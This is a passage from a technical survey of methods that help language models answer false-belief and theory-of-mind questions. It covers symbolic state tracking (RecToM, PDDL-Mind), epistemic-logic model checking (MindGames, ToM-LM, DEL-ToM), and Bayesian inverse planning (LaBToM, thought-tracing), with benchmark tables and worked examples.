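4. The question is now about the world as the last version of the story describes it. A language model answers it from the final state.

Suppose the question is where Alice thinks Bob thinks the celery is. Bob moved the celery while Alice was out of the room, so Alice's filter deletes the move. Bob's filter then runs on Alice's version of the story, so it can't restore the move, even though Bob made it. The filtered story ends with the celery in the basket, which is the answer.

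Filtering in this order lets "Alice thinks Bob thinks" differ from "Bob thinks Alice thinks", a difference SymbolicToM can't represent. But the window story would still cause trouble under the rules that Lei and colleagues use for Hi-ToM, which give a person in the room the whole state. If the state includes the fact that Alice is at the window, Bob's version includes it too, and Alice's filter then lets her see the move. Another rule would be needed to remove this fact from Bob's version.

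RecToM did better than an ordinary chain of thought on all three tests and with all four models. It also beat two other prompting methods that select what a character could know, though these aren't shown here:

| Correct answers (%), chain of thought → RecToM | Hi-ToM | BigToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.75 → 100 | 99.0 → 99.5 | 88.0 → 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.25 → 98.5 | 98.75 → 99.0 | 83.0 → 91.4 |
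| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.5 → 100 | 96.25 → 98.5 | 81.5 → 89.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.0 → 99.5 | 93.25 → 99.0 | 68.8 → 86.1 |

The perfect scores on Hi-ToM came from prompts that included rules on who observes what, for instance that only the speaker and the listener learn of a private remark. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the method for tests that specify such rules. GPT-5.4 also used about eleven times as many tokens per question as it did with a chain of thought.

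They also changed parts of the method to see which mattered. When a language model applied the update rules instead of ordinary code, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points, and with GPT-5.4 it didn't fall at all. When the program kept a list of observed events but no states, accuracy on Hi-ToM fell by 7 points with GPT-5.4 and by more than 11 with Gemma 4. The models could do the updates themselves, but they did better with a written record of the states than when they had to reconstruct them from the events.

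### What the KD45 proof covers

Lei and colleagues prove that the beliefs RecToM assigns satisfy KD45, the standard logic of belief. Let P be any version of the story, and let F(P) be the version that Alice's filter produces from it. Under their definition, Alice believes a statement in P if that statement is true in F(P). A basic fact is true in F(P) if it is part of the final state and false otherwise.

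Two of the axioms, K and D, hold because F(P) is a single consistent description. If p is true in it, and so is "if p then q", then q is true too, and p and not-p can't both be true. The other two, 4 and 5, hold because filtering twice for the same person changes nothing:

F(F(P)) = F(P)

The first round removes everything Alice couldn't have learned about, so the second round leaves the story unchanged. Alice's beliefs about her own beliefs are therefore accurate.

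This proof applies to an idealised filter, not the language model, because it assumes that F always gives the same result for the same story. In the program, a language model determines what Alice could observe, and its answer might differ the second time.

A filter can satisfy the KD45 axioms and still give a character the wrong beliefs. In one BigToM story, Leonardo sees that a tree has sturdy branches, and later one of them snaps without his noticing. The language model classified the break as something he could observe, so RecToM changed his belief and got the answer wrong. His new beliefs still satisfy the axioms, which require only that a character's beliefs be consistent and closed under implication, and that the character be aware of them. A filter that deleted nothing would also satisfy the axioms, since using it twice has the same effect as using it once. Every character would then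 believe exactly what is true, so the program would fail every false-belief task.

The definition also has a consequence that KD45 doesn't require. If Alice doesn't believe p, then p is false in F(P). Not-p is therefore true in F(P), so she believes not-p:

¬Bp → B¬p

RecToM can't represent a character who has no opinion about something. Suppose that Dana has never been in the room and has heard nothing about the celery. Her final state contains nothing about where it is, so by the definition she believes that it isn't in the basket and that it isn't in the box. A possible-worlds model avoids this because Dana's arrows can lead to both basket worlds and box worlds, whereas in RecToM each character has the equivalent of a single arrow.

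This matters for FANToM, where the right answer is often that someone doesn't know. In one conversation, Emily arrives after Gabriela has said that she likes grilling best. The correct answer is that Emily doesn't know Gabriela's favorite way to cook, but by the proof's definition, Emily believes that it isn't grilling. To answer correctly, the language model has to treat the missing fact as something Emily doesn't know, not something she thinks is false. RecToM can therefore get such questions right, but only through a step the proof doesn't cover. One could instead give each character several possible states, but then there would be more states to compute.

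### Checking each event against a rule

Researchers disagree about whether language models fail these tests because they lose track of events in the story or because they follow the events but draw the wrong conclusions about what the characters believe. Yi, Zhu and colleagues argue in *PDDL-MIND* (April 2026, later retitled *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*) that the main problem is keeping track of events. Their method is meant to relieve the model of that task and show which errors remain.

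PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a standard notation for planning problems. Like an event model, it describes each action by its preconditions and its effects, which correspond to the event model's postconditions. PDDL-Mind has seven actions: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell. A file written in advance, called the domain, gives their preconditions and effects.

A language model first translates the opening situation into PDDL facts and then the story into a list of actions. A program carries out the actions in order, skipping any whose preconditions don't hold. Finally, the language model receives the question and the record of what happened. This takes three model calls per question, while AutoToM, a competing method that estimates probabilities of beliefs and goals, averages about 27.

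Yi and colleagues used three tests. In MMToM-QA, one person searches an apartment, and the questions are about what that person believes or is looking for. MuMa-ToM has several people who act and talk, and FANToM consists of conversations.

| Correct answers (%), chain of thought → PDDL-Mind | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA, beliefs | 85.3 → 91.0 | 93.3 → 92.7 |
| MMToM-QA, goals | 43.5 → 85.7 | 51.5 → 89.0 |
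| MuMa-ToM, beliefs | 57.8 → 88.7 | 66.7 → 95.6 |
| FANToM, average | 45.3 → 78.5 | 40.5 → 79.3 |

These models are older than the ones Lei and colleagues used, and the FANToM averages include other kinds of questions, so the scores aren't comparable with RecToM's. The gains are large, but not always on belief questions. In MMToM-QA, both models were already good at those, and most of the improvement was on questions about goals.

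In the later version of the paper, Yi and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. In one test, the model's list of actions went unchecked. In another, no domain was given, so the model also had to work out what each action requires and changes, which the models did unreliably. Yi and colleagues conclude that turning the story into a list of events accounts for a substantial share of the improvement and that verified tracking accounts for most of the rest.

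Another comparison suggests that a written record can hurt performance if the model has to produce it unaided. An earlier method, DWM, splits the story into parts and prompts the model to describe the situation after each one. This lowered GPT-4o's score on MMToM-QA from 61.4% to 36%, although it helped on the other two tests. In RecToM, by contrast, GPT-5.4 was given the update rules and could apply them itself without any loss in performance. Models may therefore need the rules more than they need a program to carry them out, although these experiments used different models and tests.

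### World tracking or belief inference?

Yi and colleagues looked at 40 questions that GPT-4o still got wrong with PDDL-Mind. In 13 of them, the model had translated the story incorrectly. For example, it once treated a kitchen cabinet as a place instead of a container, so David couldn't open it in the program. In the remaining 27 questions, the record was correct but the model drew the wrong conclusion.

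One of those 27 is about Karen, who opens a microwave containing a bag of chips and closes it without taking them. The model has to say whether she is looking for the chips or a remote control. It wrote that she was probably looking for something else, since she had left the chips, but then chose the chips. From such cases, Yi and colleagues estimate that perfect tracking would only reduce the error rate from about 12% to 8%. Their case that tracking is the main problem therefore rests on the errors that PDDL-Mind removed rather than those that remain.

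But PDDL-Mind tracks what each person has seen and heard as well as the state of the world. Its domain includes the facts "seen" and "heard", and the record given to the model lists them for each person after every action. In the celery story, the important step is to work out that Alice missed the move. PDDL-Mind does this with rules the researchers wrote, before the model answers the question. So what Yi and colleagues call state tracking includes part of what others would call theory of mind.

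This makes it hard to say which ability the model lacked. If GPT-4o fails with the story alone and succeeds with the record, it may have lost track of the celery, or it may have known where the celery was and overlooked that Alice was away. Models can also fail at a later step. Lei and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jung and colleagues in which models could identify what a character perceives but still failed to infer the right belief from it. Giving a model the verified states of the world without the lists of what each person has seen and heard could help separate these explanations. If it still got the beliefs right, tracking the world would have been the problem.

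## How are belief problems translated into logic and checked by a program?

SymbolicToM, RecToM and PDDL-Mind keep records of events or beliefs in code, but a language model still reads the record and answers the question. If the language model translates the story and the question into formulas, a model checker can answer the question instead. A model checker is a program that decides whether a formula is true in a given formal model.

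### Stories made from formulas

In *MindGames*, Sileo and Lernould (2023) use a program that generates random problems in dynamic epistemic logic and turns them into English with templates, so the formulas behind each story are already known. SMCDEL, a model checker for this logic, computes the right answer.

Each problem has two to four people and one fact about each of them. There are four settings. In the first, some people have muddy foreheads, and everyone can see every forehead except their own. The second adds a mirror, so people can see their own foreheads too. In the third, people may be thirsty, and each knows only about their own thirst. In the fourth, everyone draws a red or black card, and the text lists who was shown which card.

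Everyone then hears one or more public announcements, such as that somebody is muddy or that a certain person doesn't know something. The question is whether a statement about what somebody "can now know" follows. Sileo and Lernould wrote "can" because a real person might not draw a conclusion that the logic allows.

One item in the data set, which is available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, is about Karl and Hyacinth. It is publicly announced that someone's forehead is muddy, and then that Karl doesn't know whether everyone's is. Can Karl now know that Hyacinth's forehead is muddy? The formula has these parts:

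- `VARS 1,2` lists the basic facts: 1 means that Karl is muddy, and 2 that Hyacinth is.
- `LAW Top` rules nothing out, so all four combinations are possible at first.
- `OBS Agenta:2 Agentb:1` means that Karl sees whether Hyacinth is muddy, and she sees whether he is.
- `[ ! (1|2) ]` is the announcement that at least one of them is muddy.
- `[ ! ~(Agenta knows whether (1&2)) ]` is the announcement that Karl doesn't know whether both are.
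- `(Agenta knows that 2)` is the statement to check, and `VALID?` asks whether it is true in every world that survives the announcements.

With only four worlds, we can do the checker's work by hand:

| World | After the first announcement | Does Karl know whether both are muddy? | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is muddy | Removed | | |
| Only Karl is muddy | Stays | Yes, because he sees that Hyacinth is clean | Removed |
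| Only Hyacinth is muddy | Stays | No | Stays |
| Both are muddy | Stays | No | Stays |

Hyacinth is muddy in both remaining worlds, and Karl can see her, so the statement follows. Karl knew from the start that she was muddy. The reader learns this from the second announcement, and so does Hyacinth, who can't see her own forehead.

Two language-processing researchers answered 94% of a sample of these problems correctly, and most of their errors came from confusing "know whether" with "know that". In May 2023, GPT-4 solved 70% of 20 problems and GPT-3.5 solved 60%. But a much smaller model, trained on about 11,000 of the problems, reached 83%. Sileo and Lernould assumed that the problems the smaller model answered with high confidence contained cues that let it find the answer without reasoning.

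### Knowledge instead of belief

The formulas in these problems are about knowledge, although the problems are often described as tests of belief. The `OBS` line defines what SMCDEL calls a knowledge structure. Behnke and colleagues explain that a person in such a structure considers a world possible if it agrees with the actual world on every fact the person observes. The actual world always meets this condition, so the logic is S5, as Sileo and Lernould state, and nothing anyone knows can be false.

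The celery story can't be written this way, because Alice has to wrongly believe that the celery is in the basket. If the `OBS` line lists the celery's location among the facts she observes, she knows that it is in the box. If the line leaves the location out, and she can't infer it from anything else, she doesn't know where the celery is.

SMCDEL can model belief as well as knowledge, using belief structures in which a formula for each person determines which worlds that person's arrows connect. Alice's formula could require all her arrows to lead to worlds where the celery is in the basket, wherever it actually is. MindGames doesn't use belief structures, and its announcements are truthful and public, so nobody misses any of them.

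MindGames has no false-belief tasks in the usual sense, but Tang and Belle (2024), in *ToM-LM*, divide its problems into "true-belief" and "false-belief" ones. The terms seem to refer to whether a problem's correct label is True or False, since Tang and Belle take a model's habit of answering TRUE as evidence that it can't handle false beliefs.

The label False can be misleading, because the data set also applies it to statements that the story leaves undecided. In one item, Susie can see Alan's forehead, but the reader isn't told whether it is muddy. If asked whether Susie can now know that it is muddy, a careful reader would say that depends on whether it is. The statement is true in some of the surviving worlds but not in others, so it doesn't follow from the story and is labeled False.

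### A language model writes the formula

Tang and Belle used MindGames to test ToM-LM, a method in which a version of GPT-3.5 translates each problem into an SMCDEL formula and the SMCDEL checker computes the answer. They first fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 150 problems paired with their formulas. Each prompt also contained one worked example.

They compared this with three other set-ups: GPT-3.5 answering directly without extra training, GPT-3.5 writing formulas without extra training, and a version fine-tuned on 150 problems to answer directly. The test had 200 problems, half with each label. Their percentages imply these counts:

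| Method | Right | Usable but wrong | Not usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untuned | 116 (58%) | 83 | 1 |
| Formula, untuned | 98 (49%) | 58 | 44 |
| Direct answer, fine-tuned | 152 (76%) | 48 | 0 |
| Formula, fine-tuned (ToM-LM) | 182 (91%) | 7 | 11 |

For the formula methods, "not usable" means that SMCDEL couldn't run the formula the model wrote. 78% of the formulas ran before fine-tuning and 94.5% after.

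Before fine-tuning, the model did worse when it wrote formulas for a checker than when it answered directly, partly because 44 of the formulas wouldn't run. Fine-tuning made more of the formulas run and reduced the share of these that gave the wrong answer from 37% to 4%.

The fairest comparison is between the two fine-tuned versions, which saw the same number of examples. Writing formulas scored 15 points higher than answering directly, too large a gap to be chance with 200 problems. Some of the gap may come from the labels. Tang and Belle allowed models answering directly to say "I don't know" when the story leaves the answer open, as in Susie's case, but the scoring counts that reply as wrong. A model that writes the right formula gets the expected label automatically. The untuned direct model had to guess this convention, though the fine-tuned one could learn it from its examples.

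A formula that won't run is easy to notice, so a program can ask the model to try again or fall back on a direct answer. Of ToM-LM's 18 remaining failures, 11 were of this kind. The other seven came with a valid derivation and no sign that anything was wrong.

### Wrong formulas, right answers

Some correct answers came from incorrect formulas. There are only two possible labels, so a bad translation can easily produce the correct one. Suppose the model confuses Karl with Hyacinth in the last part of the formula, which then tests whether *Hyacinth* knows that she is muddy. The answer is still yes, because she learned it from the second announcement. The formula attributes the knowledge to the wrong person, but the answer is still counted as correct.

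Tang and Belle measured how often the formulas ran and how well the answers matched the labels, but neither measure compares the model's formulas with those in the data set. If wrong formulas gave the right label half the time, only about a quarter of the untuned model's formulas that ran would have been correct, compared with over 90% of ToM-LM's. This is a rough estimate, and the true figures could differ. Comparing the formulas directly would test translation better than counting right answers.

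Tang and Belle also noticed that the untuned model mostly wrote "true-belief" formulas. Nobody in these problems can have a false belief, so this must mean that SMCDEL returned TRUE for most of them. The untuned model also favored TRUE when it answered directly, so the bias persisted even when SMCDEL computed the answer.

Tang and Belle don't investigate why this happened, but the model may have copied parts of the worked example in its prompt, or replaced a difficult statement with an easier one that does follow. It may also have written announcements that contradict each other. These rule out every possible world, so the checker returns TRUE for any statement.

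Sileo and Lernould had to guard against contradictory announcements when they generated their problems. They added a fact that appears nowhere in the story and used SMCDEL to check whether it followed from the announcements. If it did, the announcements were contradictory, and they discarded the problem. The same test would catch contradictory formulas written by a language model, but not consistent ones that misrepresent the story.

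### Logic as a source of training labels

*DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses logic to train a second model, called the verifier, to recognise bad reasoning. The language model writes a belief trace rather than formulas. The trace records, step by step, how a character's beliefs change during the story, and the verifier judges each step.

To train the verifier, Wu and colleagues built a simulator based on dynamic epistemic logic, which updates the characters' possible worlds by the product update. They generated 20,000 stories in the style of Hi-ToM, the test with questions up to fourth order, and the simulator worked out the correct belief after every event. GPT-4o-mini wrote belief traces for the same stories. Comparing the two gave a label for each step, y = 1 if it was right and y = 0 if it was wrong. The verifier, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, assigns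 each step a score f between 0 and 1. Training minimised the usual loss for such a task:

−y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f)

This is small when right steps score close to 1 and wrong steps close to 0.

To answer a new question, a language model writes many complete traces, and the verifier scores every step of each. The program then combines the step scores into one score per trace. Suppose four steps score 0.99, 0.99, 0.10 and 0.99. The average is still fairly high, at 0.77, but the lowest score is 0.10 and the product is also about 0.10. One wrong step can ruin a trace, and Wu and colleagues found that the lowest score and the product worked most reliably. The program then adds up the scores of all the traces that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

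In another version, called beam search, the language model proposes several updates after each event and continues only from those the verifier scores highest. Accuracy was similar, but the smallest models couldn't produce usable steps this way.

These are the Hi-ToM scores with complete traces, for models from 2024 and 2025:

| Correct answers (%), alone → with verifier | Traces per question | All orders | 4th order |
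|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 44.3 → 60.0 | 34.0 → 47.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,024 | 55.5 → 64.5 | 47.8 → 57.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 75.1 → 84.5 | 46.0 → 65.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,024 | 36.1 → 60.9 | 29.2 → 58.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,024 | 47.4 → 81.0 | 36.8 → 75.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 75.0 → 93.5 | 55.0 → 85.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 87.0 → 93.0 | 77.5 → 85.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 | 78.0 → 83.0 | 77.5 → 92.5 |
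| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 83.5 → 90.0 | 70.0 → 77.5 |

Every average rose, but the gains didn't consistently increase or decrease with model size. The largest gain was for Llama 3.2 3B, which came close to Qwen3-4B. GPT-4o-mini gained far more than the other OpenAI models, perhaps because the verifier was trained on GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. Some scores fell. On questions about where the object really was, GPT-4.1-mini lost 7.5 points and Qwen3-8B with beam search lost 16.5, although Qwen3-8B's average rose from 60.4% to 87%.

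Without the verifier, choosing the most common answer among the traces didn't improve accuracy, no matter how many traces there were. This would be expected if a model tends to repeat the same mistake.

The scores for the open models may be too high, because Wu and colleagues say that they selected the best way of combining step scores "for each instance". If they chose whichever way gave the right answer to each question, nobody could make the same choice without already knowing the answer.

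The verifier also helped with stories unlike its training data. On stories hand-written by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, Qwen3-4B improved from 84.4% to 89.4% and Qwen3-1.7B from 18.1% to 40.6%. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved overall but fell from 14.5% to 12.5% on the false-belief stories.

### How good the verifier has to be

Wu and colleagues describe the labels as free of noise because they come from a formal system. The verifier's judgements can still be wrong, because the verifier is a language model trained to imitate those labels. On new traces by GPT-4o-mini, it classified 99.2% of steps correctly for questions about the real location and 94.6% for first-order belief questions, but only 79.9% for fourth-order questions, where models most need help.

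A small loss in the verifier's accuracy removed almost all of the benefit. Wu and colleagues trained a second verifier from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It classified 86.7% of steps correctly on average, compared with 90.0% for the larger verifier. Qwen3-4B scored 84.5% with the larger verifier and 75.0% with the smaller one, no better than without a verifier. The two smaller Qwen3 models gained less than two points each from the smaller verifier.

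The verifier had learned to connect beliefs with events, but in one of its mistakes it didn't check that everyone in the chain of beliefs was present. In that example, Alexander has left the room, and Elizabeth moves some asparagus to a green bucket while Charlotte watches. The verifier accepted a step stating that Charlotte thinks Alexander thinks Elizabeth thinks the asparagus is in the green bucket, although Alexander didn't see the move and Charlotte knew he was gone.

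DEL-ToM therefore offers a weaker guarantee than ToM-LM, where the answer follows from the formula. In DEL-ToM, the logic guarantees only the training labels, and the choice of a trace is a statistical judgement. The chosen trace may also not be faithful to how the model reached its answer.

### What the checker can't check

SMCDEL's answer is guaranteed to be correct only if the formula accurately represents the story. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey from October 2026, similarly describes logic programs in general as reliable and explainable but dependent on input in a precise logical format.

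A very small translation error can change the answer. If a translator leaves out the `~` in the story about Karl, the second announcement becomes that Karl *does* know whether both people are muddy. The only possible world left is then the one where Hyacinth is clean, so SMCDEL outputs that Karl can't know she is muddy, which is the correct answer for the formula it received.

One remedy for translation errors is to translate the same text several times. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) does this for general logical reasoning, though it takes more computation. Several translations can reveal an occasional error, but they help less when the model misunderstands the text the same way each time. The untuned GPT-3.5's preference for TRUE suggests this might happen.

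MindGames is unusually easy to translate because its English was generated from the formulas. An ordinary program could translate it without a language model by running the templates in reverse. Each announcement becomes one pair of brackets, and three of the four settings each have a fixed pattern of who observes what. ToM-LM's 91% shows that GPT-3.5 learned the translation pattern from 150 examples, but not that it could write formulas for a story by a human author.

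The templates also settle questions that ordinary stories leave open. In one card problem, Estella has seen only her own card, and the question is whether Stephanie can know whether Estella knows the color of Stephanie's card. The official answer is yes, because Stephanie can work out that Estella doesn't know. But this requires Stephanie to know which cards Estella was shown, which isn't explicit in the text. The `OBS` line supplies this assumption by making it common knowledge who observes what. In a story about a real card game, the translator would have to decide whether that assumption is reasonable.

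Simulators also depend on such decisions. In an example from an earlier version of DEL-ToM, Wu and colleagues ask where Owen thinks Liam thinks Chloe thinks some celery is. Liam has just claimed in front of everyone that it is in a white bathtub. Under the prompt's rules, Chloe believes him because she left the original room before he did. The third-order answer is still the green bucket where Chloe last saw the celery, because the example states that public claims affect only first- and second-order beliefs. Without this cut-off, it would be natural to conclude that Owen, who also heard the claim, thinks Liam thinks Chloe now believes it. The cut-off is a convention that dynamic epistemic logic does not require, and a model that reasons sensibly without it gets the question wrong.

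### Learning who saw what

The missing information in a false-belief story is usually who saw which event. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) trains a network to infer this from the text. The network reads the story once for each character, with that character's name replaced by "you", and estimates the probability that the character saw each event.

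These estimates determine the character's arrows between worlds. A world here is a set of events that may have happened. Let w be the set of events that did happen, and W(Alice) the set of events that Alice saw. After rounding the probabilities to yes or no, Alice considers just one world possible:

B(Alice, w) = w ∩ W(Alice)

The program determines where Alice thinks the celery is from the last event she saw. To find out what Bob thinks Alice thinks, it uses only the events that both of them saw. These beliefs satisfy KD45, so they can be false, unlike the knowledge in MindGames.

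The network is trained only on the answers to first-order questions, without labels for who saw what. It adjusts its estimates until the logic produces those answers. This caused problems in early trials because a logical formula can be satisfied in trivial ways. One version of the network learned to predict that nobody observes anything. Sulc also found that a character who believes the object is nowhere correctly believes that it isn't in any of the wrong containers, so he added an axiom that everyone believes the object is somewhere.

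The trained network correctly answered 95% of first-order questions and 79% of fourth-order questions about newly generated stories, although its training included no higher-order questions. When the same network answered without the logic, its accuracy fell from 68% to 38% as the order rose. The accuracy of gpt-oss 120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, fell from 95% to 66%, even though its prompt included the rule for who believes what.

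The network scored 99% on first-order questions and 90% on fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, excluding stories that contain lies. The exact rule, applied to a correct record of who was present, scored 100% and 93%. The rule's fourth-order errors can't come from misreading the text, so some of the test's official answers must follow a different convention from the rule.

Sulc's method still needs stories generated from templates, because a program finds the events by matching known sentence patterns. He acknowledges that an ordinary parser could also recover who saw what from such stories, and that the result doesn't show that learning works better than a symbolic tracker. *OmniToM* (2026) has models extract beliefs from stories without requiring formulas, but a model checker couldn't check the resulting statements as they are.

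The simple rule for beliefs makes what Alice thinks Bob thinks always identical to what Bob thinks Alice thinks, because both are the set of events that Alice and Bob both saw. SymbolicToM has the same limitation, and both methods fail when Alice secretly watches through the window. A character also cannot believe in an event that never happened, because each set contains only real events. Sulc leaves out lies and private messages, and says they would require a second relation to record whom each person believes.

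## How are uncertain beliefs represented?

Suppose Alice comes back, notices that the basket's lid is askew and thinks the celery is probably in the box. In a possible-worlds model, she believes neither *box* nor *basket*. The same would be true if she thought the box was possible but very unlikely, because the arrows don't show how likely she finds each world. But she will look first where she thinks the celery is more likely to be.

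Probabilities can express how strongly someone holds a belief. Alice might give *box* a probability of 0.8 and *basket* 0.2. Bob, who has to guess what she thinks, may be uncertain about her belief. He may be sure that she gives *box* 0.8, or he may think there is an 80% chance that she is certain of *box*. These are different claims about Alice, so a full account needs separate probabilities for her uncertainty and for his.

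### Inferring beliefs from actions

Bayesian theory of mind is a model of how an observer works out what someone believes and wants from what they do. Chris Baker and colleagues published the best-known version in 2017. It starts with a model of how beliefs and goals produce actions: someone who wants the celery and thinks it is in the box will probably walk to the box. Bayes' rule then inverts this model:

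P(g, b | a) ∝ P(g, b) × P(a | g, b)

Here g is the person's goal, b is their belief, and a is what the observer has seen them do. P(g, b) is how probable the observer found that goal and belief before seeing the actions, and P(a | g, b) is how probable the actions would be if the person had that goal and belief. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

The last factor comes from the assumption that people act more or less rationally. For a single action, it is:

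P(a | g, b) ∝ exp(−β Q(g, b, a))

Q is the estimated cost, given the person's beliefs, of reaching the goal after taking that action, and β determines how reliably they choose the action with the lowest Q. If β is 0, they act at random. If β is 2.8, an action whose Q is one unit higher than another's is about 17 times less likely.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) tested this model with a puzzle. A player walks through a maze to collect one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each door needs a key of its own color, and closed boxes may contain keys. The people watching don't know which gem the player wants or what is in the boxes.

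In one scenario, the player picks up a red key, which is useful only for reaching the circular gem. The player also needs a blue key to reach that gem, but walks past box 1. Both the model and the human observers then assigned a very low probability to the statement that the player believed box 1 held a blue key.

The calculation is easy to follow with made-up numbers. Suppose that there are three boxes in a row and the observer initially finds each equally likely to be where the player thinks the blue key is. The player walks on from a box with probability 0.9 if they think the key is further ahead, and 0.1 if they think it is in that box or behind them. Multiplying and rescaling gives:

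| The player believes the blue key is in | At first | After they pass box 1 | After they also pass box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 33% | 5% | 1% |
| Box 2 | 33% | 47% | 10% |
| Box 3 | 33% | 47% | 89% |

A hundred people rated the player's goals and sentences about the player's beliefs in these puzzles. The model's scores for the belief sentences correlated at 0.92 with the average human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The correlation was only 0.04 for a simpler model in which the player always moves closer to the gem and never detours for a key.

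However, people didn't quite report the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. If all arrangements of keys are equally likely, "there is a red key in box 1 or box 2" starts out more probable than "there is a red key in box 1", but people didn't rate it higher for that reason. The model matched them better when every sentence started at 50%, which makes the rating depend only on the evidence:

rating = P(a | sentence true) / (P(a | sentence true) + P(a | sentence false))

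In the made-up example, this raises the final score for box 3 from 89% to 94%. When the arrangements were equally likely instead, the correlation was 0.86. Ying and colleagues suggest that people are willing to say someone believes something only if they have evidence for it.

This model explains the people who watch the player. It assumes the player knows where all the keys are, so only the observers can be uncertain. It can't represent a player who thinks a key is *probably* in box 2, or who is wrong about where it is.

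### From "probably" to a number

LaBToM, short for "language-augmented Bayesian theory of mind", removes this assumption. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the player a belief that is itself a set of probabilities. They also define a formal language for sentences about such beliefs. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, translates English into this language. "The player thinks there is likely a key in box 2" becomes:

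`believes(player, likely(exists(key(K), inside(K, box2))))`

This formula is true if the probability the player gives to a key being in box 2 is at least 0.70. Other words have their own thresholds, which the researchers adjusted to fit people's ratings:

| Word | Probability the player must give the statement |
|---|---|
| could, might | At least 0.20 |
| may | At least 0.30 |
| likely | At least 0.70 |
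| believes | At least 0.75 |
| should | At least 0.80 |
| certain, must | At least 0.95 |

A second program does the inverse planning. It considers every combination of a goal, a starting arrangement of keys and an initial belief, and simulates how the player would update that belief after looking into a box. It then weights each combination by how well it predicts the player's moves. A sentence's score is the total weight of the combinations that make its formula true, again adjusted so that every sentence starts at 50%.

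Ying and colleagues keep the number of combinations manageable by building each initial belief from three equal units of probability, spread over the possible arrangements. With one key and three boxes, this gives ten beliefs: three in which the player is certain, six in which they favor one box over another by two to one, and one in which all boxes are equally likely. The puzzles needed between 120 and 5,940 combinations, and the largest took about 20 seconds per move.

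With three units, the probability of a statement can be 2/3 or 1, but nothing in between. "Likely", "believes" and "certain" therefore all require the player to rule out every alternative, even though their thresholds range from 0.70 to 0.95. A player who gives a probability of 2/3 to a key being in box 2 doesn't count as thinking it likely. Comparisons such as "more likely in box 1 than in box 2" don't have this problem. More units would allow finer distinctions, but there would be many more beliefs to consider.

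### Why the formal language matters

LaBToM doesn't need words such as *believes* and *likely*, because a formula can compare probabilities directly. This lower-level notation can express everything that the notation with those words can, but the language model made far more mistakes when translating into it. With a grammar that prevented invalid formulas, 42% of its translations into the lower-level notation were acceptable, compared with 91% into the notation with those words.

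In one error, the model translated "The player believes that box 3 is empty" into the right comparison but added that box 3 *is* empty. LaBToM defines knowledge as true belief, so the translation turned a statement about belief into one about knowledge. As with ToM-LM's wrong formulas, the program could run this one without any sign of an error.

For the main test, participants wrote sentences about a player's beliefs in 20 new puzzles, and almost 200 other people rated a selection of them. Some sentences were about what the player believes now and others about what they believed at the start. These are the correlations with the human ratings:

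| Method | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| LaBToM, player doesn't plan to fetch keys | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| LaBToM, player knows where the keys are | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best prompt | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

LaBToM had an advantage because the researchers fitted its thresholds and β to the same ratings. But even with the worst thresholds within a plausible range, the correlation was still 0.71. GPT-4o got an image, a description of the moves and people's ratings of four other sentences about the same puzzle. It still gave high scores to many sentences that people found unlikely. Both language models are from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

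In one puzzle, the scores change with the player's moves. The player first walks away from box 3, and people and LaBToM both give a fairly high score to "The player believes that box 3 is empty". Both scores fall when the player finds box 2 empty and turns back to box 3. They fall less for the claim that the player *initially* believed box 3 was empty. The player may have changed their mind, or may have thought all along that box 3 was possible but less promising than box 2.

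LaBToM did badly on sentences about what the player initially knew. Its correlation with people's judgments was only 0.31, even when the translations were correct. In one puzzle, the player heads confidently for box 3 without having looked inside. LaBToM classifies this as knowledge if the key is there, but people tended to say that the player didn't know. They seem to require a justification, such as having seen the key. People also missed some implications that take several steps to work out, whereas LaBToM derives them all, much like the logically omniscient believers in possible-worlds models.

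LaBToM models people's judgements about a player. It doesn't show what the player really believes, since the researchers chose the moves to suggest different states of mind. It also doesn't explain how a language model reasons about beliefs, because Llama only translates the sentences.

### Hypotheses in plain language

Inverse planning requires a list of possible states and the cost of every move, which most stories don't provide. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, have a language model make the estimates instead. Their method, thought-tracing, follows one character through a story:

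1. The language model divides the story into situations and the character's actions, and notes what the character perceives.
2. It writes four hypotheses about what the character is thinking, in ordinary English.
3. At each later step, it updates each hypothesis to fit what has happened.
4. It rates how likely the character's action would be under each hypothesis, choosing from six options between "very likely (around 90%)" and "very unlikely (below 10%)". A program converts the ratings into weights that add up to 1.
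5. If a few hypotheses have most of the weight, the program draws four new ones from the old set, favoring those with high weights. If the hypotheses become too similar, the language model rewords them.
6. The language model summarises the weighted hypotheses at each step, and the summaries become a belief trace.

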